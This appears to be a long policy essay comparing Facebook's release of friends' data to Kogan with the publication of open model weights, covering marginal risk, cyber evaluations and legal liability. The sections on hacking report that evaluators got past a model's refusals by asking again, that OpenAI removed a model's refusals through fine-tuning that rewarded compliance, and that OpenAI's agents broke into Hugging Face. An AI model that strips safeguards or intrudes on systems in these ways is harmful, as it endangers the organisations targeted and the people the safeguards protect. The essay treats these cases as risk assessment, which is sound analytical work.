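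If a host bans a customer for distilling its model, the customer keeps the answers already collected, just as Kogan kept his file. Hosted models therefore have a milder version of Facebook's problem. The copier needs their own model and the computers to train it, and will probably end up with something weaker than the original. Copying also takes many requests, which gives the host time to notice and interrupt it. Facebook had similar warnings in its 2013 audit of apps, but by then each request had already delivered complete facts about someone.

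### How Meta opened, closed and reopened its models

A developer cannot cut off access to model weights it has published, because people can run their copies without connecting to the developer. It can only decide whether to publish the next model's weights, and Meta has changed its mind about this several times.

After the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to take the files down. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that so many researchers and businesses asked for an open version that the company's leaders began weekly calls to discuss the next release. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led its research laboratory, argued that outside developers would help improve the model faster and more cheaply. Other executives worried that Meta could never charge for something people were used to getting free.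 They also worried about its legal position if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg made the final decision, and Meta released Llama 2 that July.

Meta thus dropped the restriction because it had failed. Facebook had instead restricted access in 2014, after users complained about apps and managers saw that developers were misusing friends' data.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company should share the benefits of very advanced AI as widely as possible but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less.

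In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Memorandum's *Meta's AI Gamble & The End Of Open Source* (2026), a newsletter article, says the model was available only through Meta's app and website, and to selected partners through a private API. On an index of general ability, it scored 52, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model Meta had published the year before. The difference is roughly the improvement that people who relied on Meta's downloads missed.

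Meta told reporters that the existing Llama models would remain available. It had little choice, since people had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026. Meta's developer page for *Muse Spark 1.3* still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the newer models.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's assurance that the Muse family would also include open models, and within months it did. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks. It had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights only five days earlier, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Meta released the weights on 15 October, just over nine weeks after the promise, as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies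 as the same model.

Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta's stronger models, called Muse Wonder, remain available only through its own services. Muse Spark 1.3, on Meta's developer site, also has a higher version number than the one people can download.

Launching a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights has an advantage that Facebook's schedule lacked. For about ten weeks, Meta could watch how people used Muse Spark 1.2 and could have withdrawn it if something had gone badly wrong. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta also gave the model extra safety training before publishing it, because people can modify open weights. Meta used the interval to prepare for a step it could not reverse, whereas Facebook's one-year grace period prolonged access that it had already decided to end.

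### The reasons the company gave

Facebook's reasons for closing access are unusually well documented, because the Department quoted internal papers as well as speeches. The internal document of August 2013 objected to users acting as a proxy for their friends, which is almost the same reason Facebook announced publicly eight months later. The concern for users therefore seems to have been sincere, or at least not invented for the press. The evidence that money played a part concerns how Facebook treated particular developers, as it does for the company's other rules.

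Facebook's reasons for opening access are less specific. Archibong wrote that for more than a decade Facebook had believed people had better experiences when they could use their Facebook data in other services. This is plausible for someone syncing a phone's address book, but it doesn't explain why a personality quiz needed the home towns of the player's friends.

In a July 2024 essay, which Goldman quotes, Zuckerberg openly gave commercial reasons for publishing Llama. He wrote that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built. He drew this lesson from smartphones, where Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta reaches its users. He also wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, whereas publishing models would undercut the revenue of companies that sell access to them.

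Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026 makes the case on political grounds instead. He argued that everyone else would be worse off if a few companies or governments controlled the most powerful AI, and that people with competing interests would keep one another in check if all of them had it. The letter does not mention advertising, according to a word count in PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026). Meta had just reported $59.36 billion in quarterly advertising revenue, so the commercial argument of 2024 presumably still applied. Patience, an industry analyst, saw the August releases mainly as a way to get Meta's models onto devices that Meta doesn't make.

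Meta's reason for keeping Muse Spark closed in April is less clear. The safety concerns Zuckerberg raised in July 2025 may explain it, but he had expressed them only in general terms, nine months earlier. In August he wrote only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new AI laboratory was up and running, which suggests the reason was timing more than danger. The statement committed Meta to very little, although the company did publish a large model two months later.

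The letter also changed who decides on releases. Zuckerberg made the Llama 2 decision himself in 2023, but he wrote that Meta's independent directors would now approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. According to Mint, Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its criteria. Zuckerberg still controls the company, so it is unclear how often the directors will refuse him. They would have to do so before a model is published, because afterwards they could only stop the next release.

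### Whether age does the work of recall

Old copies may matter less over time. If they become useless quickly enough, a company that can only close access may not need to recall them.

Only some data about people goes out of date. Ben's birthday and home town never change, but his city, job and tastes do. Suppose that one person in ten moves to another city each year. A file collected in 2014 would then have the right city for about 81% of people after two years (0.9^2) and 35% after ten (0.9^10). The file would become steadily less useful to a political consultancy matching profiles to voters. Ben may not feel any safer, though, because the record of an embarrassing page he "liked" at nineteen would still be accurate, and it could do him more damage at forty if he runs for office.

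A file of weights does not go out of date in this way. The model's knowledge of the news becomes dated, but a model that could write a convincing fraudulent email in 2023 can still write one today. It may also become easier to use as hardware improves. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight specialised processors. Muse Spark Open has about twice as many parameters, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Each has 512 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold the weights, which would take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Part of the difference comes from the newer model's better design, which uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word.

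A published model keeps its abilities as it ages, but newer models overtake it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. At that rate, most of what the best hosted models can do today will be available to download early next year. Almost nobody planning a crime would then need last year's open model, so Meta would gain very little by recalling Llama 2 now, even if it could.

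People can do less with Kogan's file as it goes out of date. When a newer model overtakes Llama 2, its release makes less difference because people have something better, but they can still do everything they could do with Llama 2 before.

It also doesn't help much with the first open model that gives people some dangerous ability, because people have had that ability for months by the time other models overtake it. A single figure for the general gap may also hide larger gaps in particular skills, especially if some open-model developers deliberately leave out the riskiest material.

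Four months can still be valuable. If a hosted model is good at finding security flaws, software companies can use it to fix them before criminals can download an equivalent. Zuckerberg similarly suggested in August that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure important systems early. He also wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", so it is hard to dismiss a four-month lead for defenders as too short.

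All this depends on other developers continuing to publish. If every company stopped, the models already on people's computers would remain the best ones available to download, and being unable to recall them would matter for much longer. If only Meta stopped, people would turn to other models. In the test results that Meta published with Muse Spark Open, its model scored 76.4 on a coding test, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85, although Meta's model did better at choosing and using software tools. Facebook, by contrast, was practically the only source of data on its users' friends in 2015, so once it closed the connection, a developer without a special arrangement could not get the same data from another company.

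## How much harm the releases added

When people can easily switch from one downloadable model to another, withdrawing either of them prevents little harm. By the same reasoning, publishing the second one may have added little. The usual term for what a release adds is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a fraudster steals £10,000 with the help of a downloaded model and would have stolen £9,000 by writing the emails himself, the model's release added £1,000 to his victims' losses. Nobody can observe how much he would have stolen without the model, so any estimate of the added harm involves a guess. The guess is easier for Facebook than for AI models, because British investigators searched Cambridge Analytica's computers and saw what else the company had.

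### What Kogan's data added

Cambridge Analytica held a great deal of information about American voters that had nothing to do with Facebook. The ICO found documents listing some of its datasets as of September 2015. The largest, with the two that probably came from Kogan, were:

| Data | Supplier | Items per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files | L2 and DataTrust | about 50 | 160 million |
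| Consumer data | Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data | DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Personality inventories | probably Kogan | 10 | 30 million |
| Facebook "likes" | probably Kogan | 570 | 30 million |

The ICO did not name a supplier for the last two rows, but they closely match what Kogan sold. The firm also had a map of the social network among 30 million Facebook users. ForAmerica, a conservative campaign group, supplied it with 240 million "likes" on posts by 31 million people, so Kogan was not its only source of social media data.

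Multiplying the columns gives about 17 billion items from Kogan and nearly 390 billion from everyone else, so his share is roughly 4%. The ICO also mentioned an estimate that the firm bought about 130 billion items, which would make his share nearer 12%.

The number of items is a crude measure of the data's value, though. A consumer file may have dozens of columns about a person's car and mortgage, whereas one "like" for the page "Obama the worst president in US history" shows fairly clearly how the person votes. But many US states record party registration in their voter files, so a campaign could often learn this without Facebook data. The personality scores were harder to buy elsewhere, and the case that Kogan's data changed anyone's vote depends largely on them.

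Cambridge Analytica advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The firm did most of its analysis with widely used free software libraries, and the ICO saw nothing proprietary in its methods. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. That is a serious weakness, because Kogan's survey takers were only about 1% of the 30 million people in the file. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

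It is still unclear what the firm used the data for. The ICO concluded that the likely purpose was targeted political advertising, and it suspected that some of the data had played a part in the 2016 presidential election. It could not tell from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign had used any particular data from Kogan. It ruled out use in the Brexit referendum, because the data he shared with the firm was about American voters.

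### Whether personality targeting works

If Cambridge Analytica did use the scores, the scores' effect depended on whether people respond better to ads that suit their personality. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2017, from three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook. In the largest, they advertised a beauty retailer to about three million women in Britain, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. Across the experiments, ads that matched people's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not.

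The beauty campaign produced only about 390 purchases, so these large percentages represent few extra sales. If half of the women had seen matching ads and those ads had sold 50% more than the others, the matching would have accounted for about 80 sales among three million people.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the ads were not randomly assigned. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then shows each ad to the people in it who seem most likely to respond. The ads matched to personality may therefore have reached people who were more likely to respond anyway. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The experiments are weak evidence about Kogan's data for another reason. Matz's team used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools, which let anyone aim ads at people who had "liked"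 certain pages, so advertisers could target extraverts without Kogan's data.

Political opinions are probably harder to change than make-up purchases. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. That average could still hide an effect on a well-chosen minority of voters, and Cambridge Analytica claimed it could find such voters.

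Later experiments tested targeting directly, with mixed results:

- Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to choose which political message to show each person. In one study, their method beat the alternatives by an average of 70% or more, but most of the advantage came from one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one fact about a person brought no clear gain.
- Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to a person's demographic details and politics moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance.
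- Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found that political ads matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than ads that weren't, though the effects were small.
- Hackenburg and a larger team (2025) tested 19 language models in conversation with almost 77,000 people. Personalising the arguments helped much less than changing how the models were trained or what instructions they received.

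All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people read the messages, and the participants knew they were being studied. Voters see hundreds of competing messages and have weeks to forget them, so the effects in an election are probably smaller. I would guess that Kogan's scores moved very few votes, but a very small effect can decide a close election and would be almost impossible to detect afterwards.

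### The harm that had already happened

Ben lost privacy when Facebook sent his data to Kogan, and he lost more when Kogan passed it on, even if no campaign ever showed him an advertisement.

Commercial data brokers already had hundreds of facts about many of the same people, which reduces the harm the releases added but doesn't eliminate it. These people seem to have already lost their privacy about their addresses, and probably their incomes. It is less convincing to say the same of their "likes", which show what they enjoyed, believed or joked about among friends, and which many had tried to restrict to those friends.

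People can also reasonably disagree about how bad it is to lose control of personal data when nothing further happens. A stranger who copies somebody's letters has wronged them even if he never uses the copies, but most people would consider it much worse if he published them. Up to 87 million people may have suffered the milder wrong through Kogan's app, which has had more scrutiny than any other. Thousands of other apps were requesting friends' data every day in 2014, and nobody has established what became of most of it. Facebook's decision therefore also added an unknown amount of harm through lesser-known developers.

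### The same test for model weights

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of the test for AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in February 2024. They argued that researchers often showed that a model could help people do something harmful without asking whether people could already do it without the model. For example, a model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it too.

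Their framework has six steps, which they applied to sexual images that people make of someone without her consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, who make images of people they know or of celebrities.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of one earlier bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
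3. **List the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns between them.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** Anyone can train an open image model on photographs of a particular woman, after which people with no technical skill can produce images of her. There were already real victims.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Websites can still remove versions made specially for this purpose.
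6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Safer models in future would not help with those already published.

The researchers concluded that open models added considerably to this risk, but not to the risk from automated searches for security flaws in software. Hackers already had automated tools, the researchers knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same technology to find and repair the flaws first.

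The researchers found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of this analysis. The omissions did not make those studies wrong, but none of the six could show by itself how much risk open models added. The researchers also listed what their own framework leaves out, including risks nobody has thought of. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits either, so a small marginal risk is not enough by itself to justify publishing a model.

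### What open models add to hacking

The 2024 judgement about software flaws was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. That was reasonable at the time, but models have since become much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the best open and closed ones in July 2026.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

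AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over the network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-defended company.

The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did worse on this test, but a criminal with many possible victims may prefer a cheap tool that often fails to an expensive one that fails less often. Estimates of marginal risk should therefore include price as well as ability.

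Defenders have roughly those four to seven months to prepare, and after that they can expect little help from the open models' own safeguards. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Later open models have made the gap harder to measure:

- AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but remained well behind the leading American models.
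- The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. The model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.
- Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability.
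- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

Irregular's results suggest a wide gap, while Anthropic's suggest a very narrow one. This may be partly because writing an attack on one known flaw is much easier than getting through a whole network. The two comparisons also used different American models. Anthropic has some interest in the narrower figure because it competes with Z.AI and has argued for caution about powerful models, but its result is not obviously wrong.

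Criminals are also using these models on real targets. In autumn 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is much stronger evidence of misuse than existed in 2024, but it does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without an open model. Some of the hackers might have used a hosted model instead, as the group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did, but then the host would have had a chance to notice.

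### How developers estimate it before release

The most thorough published estimate by a developer is OpenAI's worst-case test of the larger of its two open models from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tried to do what an attacker would do with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, if that attacker could retrain the model but not build an equally good one.

The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests. Afterward it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory procedures. The trained model was generally the most capable open model they tested, though often by a small margin. It did worse than human experts at correcting procedures, and worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on every internal biology test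 except one, where it led by a single point.

Hacking ability improved very little. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own copy of a program, but a company might well notice them on its live systems.

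OpenAI compared its retrained model with rival open models in their ordinary form, because retraining all of them would have taken too much work. This probably overstated how dangerous OpenAI's model was relative to the others, which is the safer direction for an error. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills that a weapon-maker would need, rather than weapon-making itself. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" risk level in the company's rules, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

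*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of test suited to open models and checks for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met the standard for all four, and most met it for none.

For a small model, a comparison with what people can already download may be enough to judge how much harm its release adds. Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 35 on a general index of ability, while several models already available scored between 36 and 38, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). A criminal looking for a more capable assistant had little reason to switch to it.

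But this reasoning can go wrong when every developer uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. If each new open model raises some risk by 5%, the risk almost doubles after 14 releases (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98), though each developer could truthfully say that its model added little to the existing risk. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method and advised developers to consider total risk as well.

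On 24 October 2026, for example, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed hacking material from the training data, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. But the model still outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and nobody had independently checked the results.

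If "absolute frontier" includes hosted models, as it seems to, Moonshot could keep its promise and still publish the most dangerous open model in the world. A company that hosts a model can ban someone who uses it to hack a bank, but nobody can take back a slightly weaker model once its weights are published. The appropriate baseline is therefore what people can do with the models and supervision they have now, although supervision is much harder to quantify than performance on a test.

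### Who benefited

Facebook Platform let many people log in to other websites without creating another password, play games with friends and see who else was going to a party. Developers gained customers, and Facebook benefited because users spent more time on its site and developers bought advertising.

Few of these benefits needed the friends' data. Facebook generally ended apps' access to it in 2015, and people kept logging in to websites and playing games through Facebook. Some uses suffered, such as a calendar that collected friends' birthdays. Political campaigns also benefited before Kogan. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had an app that compared supporters' lists of friends with voter records and suggested which friends they should contact.

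Academic research is a better argument for the open API, but researchers also seem to have needed little of the friends' data. The Cambridge research that inspired Kogan's project used "likes" and test results from about 58,000 volunteers who had agreed to share their own data. When Facebook tightened its APIs further after the scandal in 2018, many academics complained that they could no longer study the platform independently. They lost that access because of the response to Kogan, not because Facebook ended access to friends' data in 2015.

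Open weights have a stronger claim, because many of their benefits depend on people having the file. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep its patients' notes private and rely on a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. Hosts regularly retire old models, so a scientist who used one may be unable to repeat her experiment a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who cannot afford to train a large model can adapt a published one to their own needs.

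Open models also help security workers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that leading closed models would not help them analyse the attack, because the safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. They used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter that month urging governments not to ban open weights. Several of the signatories publish open models or sell the chips that run them. The example still shows that withholding a capability can do harm, and an estimate of the harm added by releases has to subtract that harm.

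Some claims about competition are less certain. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that open models can help small firms build products but are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing. Developers of open models also usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

In both cases, much of the risk falls on people who get little of the benefit. Ben lost some privacy so that Ana could take a quiz, and a pensioner who loses her savings to fraud may never have used an AI model. But the pensioner may benefit indirectly if her bank or hospital uses an open model to protect her, whereas it is hard to see what Ben gained from a stranger knowing his home town.

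### Whether a capability can do worse than a dataset

Personal data can be used mainly against the people it describes. Kogan's buyers could misuse 30 million profiles, but they could not use them to break into a hospital's computers. Someone with a capable model can use it against people its developer has never heard of, and can improve it with more training or better software. The worst outcome of releasing weights is therefore much worse than that of releasing friends' data.

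Unlike personal data, a model's capabilities can also help defenders. If everyone gets a tool that finds security flaws, software companies can use it to find and repair their own, but another copy of someone's Facebook profile does nothing to protect that person. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends on the subject. A company can often repair a program in days, though many of its customers will install the repair late or not at all. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a model that is good at biology may help defenders less.

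The clearest evidence that a spreading capability has caused harm comes from sexual images, where the release is closely connected to the injury and the victims are real people. The culprit needs both a general model and photographs of a particular woman, two things this comparison has otherwise kept apart. In hacking, real attacks have now occurred, but their number and the models' contribution are uncertain. For biological weapons, the public evidence is mostly test scores. The closest to a real case in 2026 involved a closed model, when Anthropic reported that it had banned people for using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

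The lack of a catastrophe so far is less reassuring than it seems. If a release had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that killed a million people, its expected toll would be 100 deaths, yet 99.99% of such releases would lead to no attack. Nobody knows the probability, which could be far lower or, for a sufficiently capable model, far higher. Each new open model can do things that earlier ones could not, so a long run of harmless releases is weak evidence that the first one able to give an amateur serious help with a weapon will also be harmless.

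## What the law punished, and what it could require of a weight release

Most of the authorities that pursued Facebook did not have to settle how much harm Kogan's data had done. They argued about what the company had told people and what it had failed to check. These are the main cases that ended in a payment or an order to pay:

| Year | Who brought the case | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
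| 2018 | ICO | Unfair processing and weak security | £500,000 fine |
| 2019 | FTC and US Department of Justice | Misleading users, breaching a 2012 order, inadequate privacy programme | $5 billion penalty |
| 2019 | SEC | Misleading investors | $100 million penalty |
| 2022 | Facebook users in the US | Sharing data without consent | $725 million settlement |
| 2024 | Australia's privacy regulator | Disclosing data improperly and protecting it poorly | A$50 million payment scheme |
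| 2025 | Meta shareholders, against directors and officers | Failing to oversee privacy compliance | $190 million settlement |
| 2026 | Six US states | Conduct related to Cambridge Analytica | $459.2 million settlement |
| 2026 | New Mexico | Misleading the public | $25 billion penalty, which Meta says it will appeal |

### What the authorities had to prove

Three of the six counts in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 complaint against Facebook concerned friends' data. They covered the misleading privacy settings, the extra year of access after the April 2014 announcement, and the private exceptions for favoured developers. The fourth count was that Facebook lacked the privacy programme it had agreed to maintain, since it relied on enforcing its rules but enforced them inconsistently. The last two counts, which did not involve developers, concerned facial recognition and the use for advertising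 of phone numbers that people had supplied for security.

The penalty was so large because of the 2012 order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. By 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation, so $5 billion was equivalent to about 118,000 violations at the full rate. The Department mentioned that Facebook could not trace most of the data it had given out, but as evidence of poor record-keeping, not as a separate offence.

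The ICO came closer to punishing the release itself. It found that Facebook had given apps access to people's data without clear and informed consent, and had not adequately checked the apps or their developers. It did not have to show that Cambridge Analytica had received any British user's data, because exposing people to a serious risk was enough. The £500,000 fine was the maximum under the law at the time. Under the law that replaced it in May 2018, the limit for Facebook would have been 4% of worldwide turnover, or more than $2 billion. Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2019 and paid without admitting liability.

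The SEC's case was that Facebook kept telling investors user data might be misused when its staff knew it already had been. The case did not depend on whether Facebook should have shared the data. Two of the provisions the SEC relied on require only negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive investors.

The users' lawsuit in California dealt more directly with the loss of privacy. Facebook argued that people who had shared information with friends no longer had a privacy interest in it. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in 2019 and held that the disclosure was itself an injury, even if it caused no further harm. Facebook settled in 2022, and the average payment was about $30. The Australian scheme also covers people who suffered only general concern or embarrassment. Only 53 people in Australia had installed Kogan's app, but the regulator said the app had exposed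 311,127 people's data to possible disclosure.

### The New Mexico verdict

The largest penalty came last, on 21 October 2026, when Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. In September a jury had found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading (The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, 2026). Some of those statements concerned hate speech and misinformation, so the whole sum should not be attributed to Kogan. Mathew wrote, "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false" (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

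EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026) reports 43,899,725 violations, about twenty times the state's population. The jury reached that number by counting the Facebook users or residents who were the audience for each misleading statement. At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the total would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced the penalty to roughly $570 per violation. The judgment accrues 15% annual interest, or $3.75 billion a year, while Meta appeals.

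The penalty therefore grew with the number of people Facebook addressed, not the number whose data Kogan obtained. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports Meta's objection that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. Meta asked the judge for no more than $3.45 billion. Legal experts said the company had a strong basis for seeking a reduction (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*), so the final sum may be much smaller.

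Other states accepted far less. The six in the table settled as part of a $17.1 billion agreement that mostly concerned teenagers' mental health. The District of Columbia had still not settled, according to Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn in *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*.

### The Canadian question

A Canadian case may come closest to deciding what a company owes after it has handed something over. Canada's Privacy Commissioner took Facebook to court over Kogan's app and lost in 2023, when a judge held that Facebook's duty to safeguard information ended once it had disclosed it to an app. In September 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision, finding that Facebook had neither obtained meaningful consent nor safeguarded the data. Perlaw's *Facebook v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* calls the case a landmark in Canadian privacy law.

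Facebook appealed again, to the Supreme Court of Canada. *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, a briefing by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies two issues for the judges: what counts as meaningful consent, and how far an organisation must monitor the third parties to whom it discloses personal information. The judges heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved their decision, according to the court's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. They had not ruled by early September.

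If Facebook loses, companies that share personal data will have to vet the recipients more carefully. In National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants*, the privacy lawyer David Fraser made this point about the 2024 ruling. He thought companies could still rely on their partners' good faith but would want to show they had no reason for suspicion. Facebook would have struggled to show this about Kogan after May 2014, when it refused his request for extended permissions. A developer that publishes weights to everyone has no partner to investigate, so even a strict ruling would be hard to apply to it. The Canadian law also covers only personal information.

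### What an honest developer could still be liable for

These authorities penalised Facebook for false statements, missing consent and missing checks, and none penalised it for being unable to get the data back. If a developer publishes a model and states plainly that it cannot recall the weights, that users can remove the safeguards, and that it will not know what they do with the model, nobody could accuse it of promising control that it did not have.

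A developer that releases weights could still mislead people in other ways, such as by exaggerating its safety tests or suggesting that it enforces its licence when it never has. If it is a listed company, it might warn investors that criminals could misuse its model when it already knows that they have. The SEC's case against Facebook would fit that almost exactly.

Data protection law would apply if someone could extract personal data from the model. Disclosing the risk would protect the company less here, because a company cannot excuse weak security by announcing it. The grounds for the ICO's fine could therefore apply to a model that reveals people's addresses, though they have little to do with a model that helps people break into computers.

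Under US law, the FTC can also act against a company that has made no false statement. It can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A pensioner cannot control what software a fraudster uses, so the FTC could at least try this argument against a developer. But it would have to show that the release was likely to add substantial injury and that the benefits of open models did not outweigh it, which is much harder than comparing a company's statement with its conduct. Even if the FTC won, its usual remedy for a first violation would be an order about future behaviour, and the weights would already be public.

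A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Llama 2's long list of forbidden uses gave critics something to hold Meta to, but Muse Glimmer's Apache licence gives them much less. Any duty to test a model or limit its release has to come from rules written for AI.

### The European Union's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely.

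Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails that last condition if it limits use to research, sets a threshold on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Llama 2's limit of 700 million users would disqualify it, and the $20 million condition in Muse Spark Open's licence probably would too. Muse Glimmer's licence should qualify. The guidelines allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, so a developer can keep such terms and still get the exemption.

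The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times that. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but publishing the weights does not remove any of these duties.

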